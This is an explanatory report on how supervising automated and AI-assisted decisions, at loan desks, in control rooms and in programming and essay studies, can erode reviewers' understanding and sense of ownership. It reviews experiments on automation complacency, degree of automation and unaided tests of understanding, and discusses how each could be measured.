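# How overseeing automated decisions can erode human understanding and ownership, and how to measure it

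## What do understanding and authorship of an automated decision mean?

Banks, hospitals, public offices and software firms use computer programs to make, draft or recommend decisions, and have a person watch or approve the results. This report calls each of these outputs an automated decision, whether or not a person approves it, and calls the person who monitors, checks or approves it the reviewer. Studies of machinery call this person the operator. Organizations that work this way assume that reviewers understand the decisions well enough to stop bad ones and will take responsibility for the decisions they let through. Psychologists and engineers were already questioning whether reviewers understood the decisions that well in the early 1980s, when the machines ran process plants and flew aircraft.

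A loan officer might sign off 200 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. Every application comes with a score and a recommendation from a credit model. Turnaround is quick, few borrowers default and complaints are rare. Then an applicant asks why the bank turned her down. The officer approved the refusal that morning but can only point to the score on the screen. Speed, defaults and complaints are output measures, which describe what the officer and the model achieve together, and none of them changed when the officer lost the ability to answer.

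### What a person who understands a decision can do

For someone supervising an automated decision, understanding it means being able to explain it, predict how it would change if the facts were different, spot when it is wrong, and carry on without the system. An officer with this understanding could tell the applicant that repayments on her existing debts took up too much of her income, and that paying off her car loan would probably change the answer. The officer would also notice if the system had counted a closed credit card as open, and could decide the case from the file when the system was down.

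People can have some of these abilities without the others. In *Replies*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2020) borrows the case of a student who can use an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to show why some planets seem at times to move backwards across the sky, but cannot explain why in words. To rule out luck, Elgin would ask her to show what would happen if Mercury were a bit further from the sun. If the displays stay correct, Elgin sees no reason to deny that the student understands. Similarly, a test that asked only for explanations would underrate an officer who reliably sends back the wrong scores but explains them badly.

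According to Elgin in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, a person understands a topic when they endorse, on reflection, a connected network of commitments about it. The network must be based on fact, respond to evidence, and let the person draw non-trivial inferences, argue and perhaps act. Philosophers often describe this as grasping the topic, and Elgin explains that a person who grasps something knows how to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook. By Elgin's account, this student does not grasp the topic because they do not know how to use the facts.

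Documents fall short for the same reason. Elgin writes that books, journals and web sites contain an understanding of evolution, but their existence doesn't show whether any particular person understands it. A bank may likewise hold full technical documentation of its credit model and a logged reason for every refusal while nobody on the loan desk can reason from either. Elgin also discusses a physician who hasn't looked at a patient's test results but hears from an intern that they show pancreatic cancer. Although the intern may well be right, it seems irresponsible for the physician to deliver the diagnosis, because the patient will ask detailed questions about his condition and what would happen if circumstances were different, and she can't answer them.

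In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) applies the point to the engineering assurance case, a documented argument that a system is dependable enough for a given use. He warns that automation can make these documents faster to produce, more numerous and more consistent in appearance while fewer people understand the system they describe. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial, so the warning is a testable hypothesis.

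Elgin's account of understanding includes endorsement, which fits a reviewer badly. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, objects that a creationist professor who teaches evolution expertly but believes none of it surely understands evolution. Elgin answers that the professor understands the theory, much as a historian of science understands phlogiston, but does not understand how the diversity of life came about. Whether or not this reply succeeds in general, its distinction is useful for loan officers. An officer may know exactly how the credit model arrives at a score and still think the score is a poor guide to whether this applicant will repay. To catch an error, the officer needs some understanding of both the model and the applicant, and must reject the output, so the four abilities do not include agreeing with it.

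Understanding also does not require a complete and literally true picture. Elgin argues that scientists understand gases through idealised models that are strictly false, because the inaccuracies do not matter for the purpose. An officer can use a rough rule, such as that scores drop sharply once debt repayments pass a third of income, without knowing any of the model's coefficients. The rule is good enough if the officer's predictions are correct and the officer knows roughly where it stops holding.

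### Feeling, control and responsibility

People may mean several things when they call a decision theirs. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes the sense of agency as the feeling of being the origin of one's actions and of controlling them and their consequences. When this feeling concerns who made a decision, it is called the sense of authorship. Researchers ask people about it directly or infer it from intentional binding, a shortening of the perceived time between an act and its effect. Ownership is more of an attitude. People own a decision when they regard it as their own and are ready to answer for it. Causal control is the fact that the outcome would have been different had the person acted differently. Formal responsibility comes from a law, contract or job description that names who must answer for the decision, whatever that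 person felt or could have changed.

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) analysed more than 60 interviews with employees and managers at a lending company where an AI system had taken over the loan decisions. According to the German science news service idw, a loan consultant could neither alter nor reject the system's decision, yet had to convey it to the customer and justify it plausibly. The consultant therefore had a formal duty to defend the decision but no causal control over it. It is harder to tell what consultants felt about any single loan, since the interviews concerned professional role identity, that is, how people define themselves through their work. Of two consultants with identical job descriptions, one might defend a refusal as the bank's and therefore hers, while the other might tell the customer that the computer decided.

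People can also feel more in control than they are. Pagliari and colleagues note that the sense of control may be an illusion, and that designers could deliberately induce it to keep operators engaged, which raises ethical questions. For example, a bank could easily add a confirmation button that has no effect on the decision.

Understanding varies independently of ownership. A conscientious officer may take full ownership of a refusal he cannot explain, and a former credit analyst may be able to explain perfectly a refusal that she regards as the machine's. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, observes that organisations put people into automated processes to correct recommendations, to help users deal with the system, or to assign accountability and liability. Assigning accountability and liability requires only a name on a form, so organisations have a reason to overlook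 the difference between understanding and ownership.

### Three ways to supervise a machine

How much a reviewer gets to think about a case depends on how the organisation divides the work. The officer may read the file, use the program to add up the debts, and then decide. Or the program may decide and the officer approve each output before it takes effect, as at the desk with 200 applications. Under monitoring by exception, the program handles ordinary cases by itself, and the officer steps in only when it flags a case or when something on a dashboard looks wrong.

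The vocabulary for these arrangements is not settled. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles for the user of an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks), one of which is the "approver". The agent requests the approver's involvement only when it encounters a failure, reaches a high-risk state, or needs approval for an action, so the role is closer to monitoring by exception than to signing every output. The paper lists how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open question for this role.

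Real workplaces mix these forms. The research institute HIIG found that several people, including front-desk staff and risk analysts, usually take part in a bank's lending at different stages and often intervene actively. The single officer with a queue of scores is therefore a simplification, and two or three people may share the understanding of one loan.

Degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs and how late a stage it reaches between gathering information and acting. A program that only collects payslips has a low degree of automation. One that scores the application has a higher degree, and one that sends the refusal letter has a higher degree still. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles and that Parasuraman and colleagues later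 refined into a model of types as well as levels of automation.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will probably happen next. It differs from understanding how the system works because it goes out of date. An officer can know the credit model well and still be unaware that a faulty data feed has been lowering the scores of self-employed applicants since Monday. Pagliari and colleagues list loss of situation awareness among the likely contributors to the out-of-the-loop problem, which is the difficulty people have in noticing a failure and taking over after watching a machine do the task.

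Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a radiologist who uses a very accurate program and, by the hundredth scan, has drifted from evaluating the image to confirming the program's output. That radiologist may still be perfectly able to read a scan. Because automation bias is a failure to use an ability, more training in radiology would not obviously cure it.

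### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the ability itself would decline, starting with the system's designer. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

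Taking over from an automated system requires skill. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas under an inexperienced operator the output swings above and below the target. This physical skill deteriorates without use, so a former expert who now only monitors may have become a beginner again, who will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last correction.

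Knowledge suffers in a similar way. People retrieve what they use often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom instruction without practice. Awareness of the plant's current state also takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who must act on an alarm immediately don't have that time. They also take over when something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which calls for more skill than average, but automation has removed the practice that would have built that skill.

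The operator cannot simply watch and leave the rest to a supervisor, because the supervisor's skills need practice too. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her most serious objection is that the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the company installed it to decide faster, or on more factors, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear whether it is good enough to assess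 them, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible.

She also noticed that the damage takes time to appear. The people who monitored the automated plants of 1983 had once run plants by hand, and she reports a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, a bank that puts former underwriters in charge of its new credit model can draw on their experience, so its early results are weak evidence of how the desk will cope once they retire. She therefore concludes, in what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

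Bainbridge thought that monitoring also harms people's attitudes. She describes it as a very boring job with a lot of responsibility, which offers no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility demands. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and only part of it applies to office work. Refusing a loan does not require fine timing, and a reviewer can often set a case aside and think, which is when Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers. The argument also depends on the human rarely stepping in. She concedes that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in controlling and thinking about the process, and the same should hold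 for a loan officer who reworks 30 of 200 files. She also cites simulator research in which control was better with an autopilot than without one when the pilot's surroundings were complex. The part about knowledge carries over to office work more readily. The World Economic Forum article applies it to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none, and claims that better AI can weaken oversight, but it offers no measurements of such lawyers.

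Measurement is difficult because an output measure combines the performance of the person and the machine. Suppose that at one loan desk the program gets 10 of 200 applications wrong and the officer corrects 8 of them. At another desk, a better program gets 2 of 200 wrong and the officer corrects neither. If neither officer spoils a correct decision, both desks are right 99 per cent of the time. But the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, is 80 per cent at the first desk and zero at the second. Two errors are too few to show whether the second officer could not see them or did not look. The accuracy figure correctly shows that both desks serve applicants equally well. It is an open question how much such figures can reveal about whether the officers could explain a refusal, catch the next error or run the desk alone, and whether they regard the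 decisions as theirs.

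## How can results stay good while understanding falls?

The two loan desks were equally accurate because one had a better program and a less effective officer. A single desk can also stay as accurate over time while its program improves and its reviewers become less effective. In an invented example, a lender's system decides 10,000 applications and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. The reviewers catch and correct 80 per cent of these errors and never change a correct decision to a wrong one. That leaves 40 errors, so 99.6 per cent of the decisions are right. Some years later, the lender has a better system that gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, or 50 in 10,000, and the reviewers catch and correct 20 per cent of those errors. That again leaves 40 errors, so accuracy is still 99.6 per cent.

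The share of decisions that are still wrong after review is:

remaining error = system error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The fall in the catch rate doesn't show up in final accuracy, but it matters when conditions change. Suppose a recession alters which borrowers repay, and the system now gets 1,000 of every 10,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those errors miss 200, while reviewers who catch 20 per cent miss 800.

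The example keeps the catch rate fixed during the recession, but the real rate might rise if reviewers noticed the wave of errors and looked harder, or fall if they had too many bad cases to cope with. The example also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. Each time they did, they would add an error to the lender's total. With the better system, overturning one correct decision in 200 would create about 50 new errors, more than the 40 that reviewers missed.

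A low catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers lack understanding, because they may not have looked. The lender can calculate the rate only if it knows where some of the errors are, for instance because it planted them (seeded errors). Still, researchers have tested several of the reasons to expect attention and understanding to decline together as a system improves.

### Watching instead of deciding

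An officer who decides a case has to look for the relevant facts, put them together and choose, but one who watches a program decide can see the same facts on the screen without using them. Psychologists call this a shift from active to passive processing.

In a 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while it was working. The researchers considered several explanations, including poor vigilance and changes in feedback, and concluded that passive processing was the most likely.

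Short spells of watching seem to do less harm. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 young adults three simulated flight tasks on one screen. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch four gauges for abnormal readings, and hold two fuel tanks at a set level. For 18 of them, software took over one task for ten minutes at a time and then handed it back. The software occasionally performed badly, for example by letting the target drift. Participants later reported noticing 50 per cent of these lapses in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauge task and 25 per cent in the fuel task. The experimenters avoided asking about lapses after every spell so that people would not start looking for them.

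Although the participants missed at least half the lapses, they performed the task about as well after taking it back as before. Each automated task had only six participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether skills fade over months or years. But the result suggests that people can lose track of what a machine is doing long before they lose the ability to do the job themselves.

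### Rare errors and little feedback

An officer who approves 200 applications a day would encounter about four errors a day with the older system in the example and about one with the better system. The officer therefore gets less practice at recognising errors with the better system and has less reason to expect one in the next file.

The officer also gets poor feedback, because a missed error usually looks the same as a correct decision. If the officer approves a bad loan, the borrower may not default until a year later, when nobody remembers the file. If the officer wrongly refuses a good applicant, there is no loan to show whether the applicant would have repaid.

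A second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in the same report had both features. It used 24 adults aged 19 to 43 and the same three flight tasks. They always did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand, while software watched the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, the participant had to notice the gauge and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the gauge reset ten seconds after the fault began. Pressing the right key brought the pointer back to the centre at once, but participants who missed a fault got no such feedback.

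For half the participants, the software detected the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 depending on the person. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first period, but in all 11 later periods people with steady software caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed. People with alternating software were catching more than 80 per cent of those faults after about 40 minutes. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and people who had been using steady software improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

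This behaviour is often called complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that when a machine keeps behaving the same way, people form an opinion of it early and stop revising it. Their results fit that idea better than the simpler explanation that people overlook errors because errors are rare. Participants whose software behaved consistently did equally badly whether it missed two or seven faults every ten minutes. However, even two missed faults in 16 is a very high error rate for a good credit model, so the experiment can't show what happens when a reviewer meets one error in 200 cases.

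*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind, with 40 participants in total and four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting faults when the software's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the faults very efficiently, and equally well in both conditions.

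So complacency in these experiments depended on having other work to do. In the 1992 version, the experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also to keep supervising the software. Neglecting the gauges was partly a sensible response to those instructions. A loan officer with a queue, a telephone and a turnaround target is in a similar position. An officer who only had to check decisions might do better, but half-hour sessions can't show whether that would last through an eight-hour day. Attention lapsed quickly in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited.

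### Less effort as the system improves

Even a reviewer who knows exactly how often the system errs may have good reason to check less as it gets better. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works this out in a small mathematical model of a recruiter. A candidate is either good or not. A program gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and a more precise program gives good candidates signals closer to 1 and the others signals closer to 0. If *p* is the share of good candidates in general and *a* is the program's precision, with *a* = 1 meaning that the signal is worthless, the probability that a candidate with signal *s* is good is:

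s^(a−1) × p / [s^(a−1) × p + (1−s)^(a−1) × (1−p)]

The recruiter can accept the program's verdict or examine the candidate, at a cost *C*, and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so examining yields 1 − *C*. Examining is worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is suitable lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the program's verdict is so likely to be right that checking it would gain less than *C*.

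As an invented example, suppose half the candidates are good and examining one costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision. In the model, the recruiter then examines every candidate whose probability of being good is between 10 and 90 per cent.

| Program's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Catch rate | Decisions wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
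| 87.5% | 41% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% |

As the program improves, the recruiter examines fewer candidates and catches a smaller share of the errors. The final error rate first rises and then falls, so a more precise program can lead to worse decisions, which is Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result. The recruiter's choices are rational throughout, because the saved effort is worth more to the recruiter than the extra mistakes, though an employer may value a mistake differently. The model also assumes that an examination always reveals the truth, which overstates how reliable human judgement is, and Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a more realistic version would give a curve of a different shape.

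To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without a program. The others used one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or practically always, and they knew how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 4 applications without the program and 8 with it, getting feedback on each, then assessed the other 32 without feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

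Recruiters without a program spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 75 per cent program about 30, and those with the 85 per cent program about 19. Recruiters followed the 75 per cent program's advice about 53 per cent of the time and the 85 per cent program's about 74 per cent. The two groups with programs differed significantly in time spent, but not in clicks per application, another measure of effort.

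The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Unaided recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 75.4 per cent for those with the 75 per cent program and about 74.4 per cent for those with the 85 per cent program. The difference between the two programs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better program led to worse assessments depends on a ten-point score that also includes how confident the recruiter was. Recruiters with the 75 per cent program scored about 0.3 points higher than unaided recruiters, and those with the 85 per cent program scored about 0.1 points higher. The difference between the programs on this score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

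In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. Recruiters would have been right 85 per cent of the time instead of 74 if they had accepted everything from the better program. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the instructions described the two programs in almost the same words, but he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

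Collins's objection is strong for this task. Recruiters with the practically perfect program were right only about 85 per cent of the time, so they must have overturned correct advice in roughly 15 per cent of cases. Unlike the reviewers in the 10,000-case example, they made the results worse.

The timings also don't fit the model neatly. It predicts the most careful examination when a program is worthless, so recruiters with no program should have taken at least as long as those with a mediocre one, but they were about ten seconds quicker. Recruiters with the better program weren't noticeably faster than those working alone. The mediocre program seems to have given recruiters more to think about, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice against their own opinion. Dell'Acqua did not test whether recruiters could explain their choices, so the experiment is evidence about effort and not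 directly about understanding.

### What 18 experiments show together

If people pay less attention as machines do more, then more automation should improve results when the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. (DOA means degree of automation.) The main evidence is a meta-analysis they and others published in 2014, which statistically combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

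The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the researchers compared rankings. In each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated. They also ranked the versions by their results, giving two versions different ranks only if the difference between their results was statistically significant. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a better result, to −1, when it always goes with a worse one. They then averaged the values across experiments.

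The average for routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. The average for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand was −0.34 across nine experiments, five of which pointed to harm. Situation awareness averaged −0.29 across 11 experiments, which was only just statistically significant. Five showed a loss of awareness, four no effect and two a gain. The 1995 navigation experiment was among the clearest cases of harm, at −0.84 for both manual performance and awareness.

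The averages are crude, and the direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Ranking discards the size of an effect, and a small experiment that narrowly missed significance counts the same as one that found no difference. The figure for situation awareness also combines direct tests of what people knew with errors such as following wrong advice, which people may make because of automation bias even when they know the situation well.

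The harm appeared to be greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. These are the middle two of four stages, in which a machine gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. At a loan desk, this is the step from a program that adds up an applicant's debts and estimates the risk to one that recommends a refusal. Six of the experiments compared systems that stopped at analysis with systems that also chose an action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. But the meta-analysis's table shows that only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little evidence. The researchers suggest that choosing the action themselves keeps people aware of the situation.

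Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the studies in the meta-analysis, reports a different result for this step. In the experiment, 30 people did a simulated control task with various divisions of labour between person and computer. When the computer chose among the options, people had higher situation awareness and a lower workload, but performance improved only slightly. Automating the execution of the chosen action helped performance most while everything worked, but people recovered less well when the automation failed.

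Perhaps people who no longer had to choose could pay more attention to what was going on. Whatever the reason, different kinds of automation harmed awareness and the ability to take over. An organisation that tested only whether its reviewers knew what was happening could therefore miss a problem with their ability to take over. The experiment also makes it hard to recommend a general rule that people keep the choice and automate everything else.

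### The dispute over control rooms

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that designers can learn little about complex workplaces from such results. They examined the four experiments whose participants were not students, plus their own, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full control-room simulator. Across the five, they found little sign of the predicted pattern. With more automation, routine performance was better for airline pilots but worse for military personnel planning drone routes. The level of automation made no significant difference to any result in the other two earlier studies, one with air traffic controllers and one with active-duty military personnel. The nuclear operators' situation awareness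 rose with automation.

The five studies, four inconsistent and one surprising, are a good reason to be cautious about applying laboratory results to professionals, but a weaker reason to think that professionals escape the harm. Only the study of air traffic controllers provided a figure for how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed, which is when the harm should be greatest.

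Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degree of automation is a useful idea in a real workplace. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had started with policies based on fixed levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not form a single scale from less to more automated. A bank would have the same difficulty if its system gathered documents automatically, left the risk assessment to an officer and sent out the decision letter by itself.

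In a 2019 paper, Jamieson and Skraaning presented the nuclear experiment in full as a test of the lumberjack effect and concluded that it did not support the effect. Operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised system. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that in the scenarios counted as failures, a valve in the plant did not close, but the support system kept working. Good support would be expected to help, or at least do no harm, when the equipment breaks. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself disappears or gives wrong advice. In lending, the relevant failure would be a credit model that miscounts an applicant's debts, rather than an applicant who unexpectedly loses her job.

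Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which had operators judge how important various readings were in a given state of the plant. An operator may know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. On this view, the experiment partly measured operators' general knowledge of the plant, which a few hours with a new support system would probably not change much. The experiment also included no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance when the automation failed. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the operators' answers to questions about out-of-the-loop problems did follow the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

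Wickens and colleagues are defending their own theory, and the operators' opinions are weaker evidence than their performance would have been. But the point about the valve seems right, and it is enough to show that the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, though the study doesn't support it either. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces. To settle it, researchers would have to let experienced staff work with a reliable system for some time, measure their routine results, and then make the system itself fail or give wrong advice without warning.

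## What do people understand after AI has done the work?

Dell'Acqua's recruiters got a rating from a program but still chose whom to interview. Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, can take over much more of a job. A loan officer could have it read the file, recommend an outcome and draft the refusal letter, then sign the letter without ever working out the reasons it gives. The letter may be excellent, but to find out whether she understands it, the bank would have to give her an unaided test, in which she explains the refusal or decides a similar case without the AI. Researchers have recently run tests like this on programmers and students, and some have compared the results with the quality of the work people produced with AI.

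### Learning a programming library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library (ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran, and writing a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could read their code and write the whole solution on request.

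Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The questions covered the ideas behind Trio, what given pieces of code do, and what is wrong with faulty ones. They therefore touched on three of the four abilities that make up understanding: explaining, predicting and spotting errors.

The AI group did slightly better on the tasks. Everyone in it completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The AI group was also about two minutes faster on average, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.39). But it averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. By either measure, the average AI user scored lower than roughly three-quarters of the people who coded by hand.

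The gap was widest on questions about faulty code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors of their own to fix. Their median was three, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors, such as failing to wait for a function to finish, forced people to figure out how Trio works.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

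| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
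| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as people without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. The 86 per cent in the top row comes from only two people. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between asking for explanations and understanding. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

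Some participants pasted the assistant's code, and others retyped it. Retyping took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores, which suggests that thinking mattered more than typing. Making a loan officer retype the AI's reasons for refusing a loan would probably teach her little too.

The experiment's main weakness is that it quizzed participants immediately after about an hour of learning something new. They received a flat fee and did not need to know Trio for a job. The result is most relevant to a trainee learning to assess loans with AI, and much less so to an underwriter who learned the work years ago and now supervises a program.

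### Repairing a program without AI

A quiz can't show whether people could carry on without the system. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested that ability in 78 novices, all students or recent graduates of short coding courses. They had 90 minutes to build a web application that lets students choose courses and warns them when two clash. A third worked by hand, a third used an AI model freely, and a third used the same model but had to explain its code before they could add it to their program.

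Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, put a fault into each program and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it. The altered program no longer waited for the database to confirm that a student had enrolled, and no longer undid the change if enrolment failed. A course would therefore appear on the screen but vanish when the user refreshed the page.

| | By hand | Free use of AI | AI with explanations |
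|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the program on automatic tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time spent building it | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Of the 26 people who used AI freely, 20 could not repair their own program, even though the group looks strongest on quality and speed.

Whenever people in the explanation group tried to add a block of AI code, a window opened and they had to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates (changes to the information the program keeps track of). A second AI model marked the answer from 1 to 5. Restating the code earned 1, naming one relevant feature earned 2, and explaining how the parts worked together and why earned 3, the pass mark. People who scored lower got two or three guiding questions and had to try again. They needed 2.4 attempts on average,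 and 62 per cent of the rejected answers merely repeated the person's request to the AI or the names in the code. At first, 72 per cent of the group called the window annoying or an obstacle.

The result is impressive, but the test favoured this group. The questions in the window were about state updates, and Sankaranarayanan planted the fault in a state update. These participants had therefore practised explaining the mechanism that later broke, and a fault elsewhere in the program might have shown a smaller benefit. They also got what amounted to tutoring from the second model and spent about 16 minutes longer on the program. Sankaranarayanan concedes that the interruption itself might have helped. The experiment supports the combination of questions, feedback and extra time, but it can't isolate the effect of explanation.

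The comparison with people who worked by hand is also hard to interpret. They had met only 42 per cent of the requirements when time ran out, so they may have had less code to search for the fault. The paper confirms only for the two AI groups that the enrolment feature worked beforehand.

Sankaranarayanan calls the gap between what people can produce with AI and what they can repair alone "epistemic debt", and calculates it as:

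epistemic debt = average score of the programs − share of people who repaired the fault

This gives 69.3 points for free use of AI, 27.6 for AI with explanations and −4.0 for working by hand. The formula is a poor one for an organisation to copy, because it subtracts the percentage of people who could repair the programs from the programs' average test score. If a better AI model raised that average by five points while just as many people could repair the programs, the "debt" would grow by five points although nobody understood any less. Reporting the two figures side by side is more informative than subtracting one from the other.

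Among the people who used AI freely, the six who repaired their programs had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 for the rest. People chose how to use the AI, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked more questions.

### Essays, memory and authorship

Programmers at least have to get their code working, whereas someone can hand in an AI-written essay after barely reading it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. In every session of the four-month study, the researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain through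 electrodes on the scalp (EEG).

The clearest result was about memory. According to the blog post *MIT just Published the First Brain Scan Study of ChatGPT Users*, 83 per cent of ChatGPT users in the first session could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 11 per cent in each of the other groups. With 18 people in each group, that is 15 people against 2, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

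But quoting a sentence is a narrow test of understanding. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can understand an essay without remembering its wording, and that AI-written sentences may be more complicated and harder to recall. The study's researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have tested understanding better, but they did not report the results.

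ChatGPT users also reported the lowest sense of ownership of their essays. Stanković and colleagues object that the interview asked about perceived authorship, and that the answers may reflect how much of the essay participants had written. Someone who pastes in most of an essay and says it is only partly hers is describing it accurately. The answers also don't show whether participants would stand by their essays and defend the arguments in them, which is what ownership of a decision requires.

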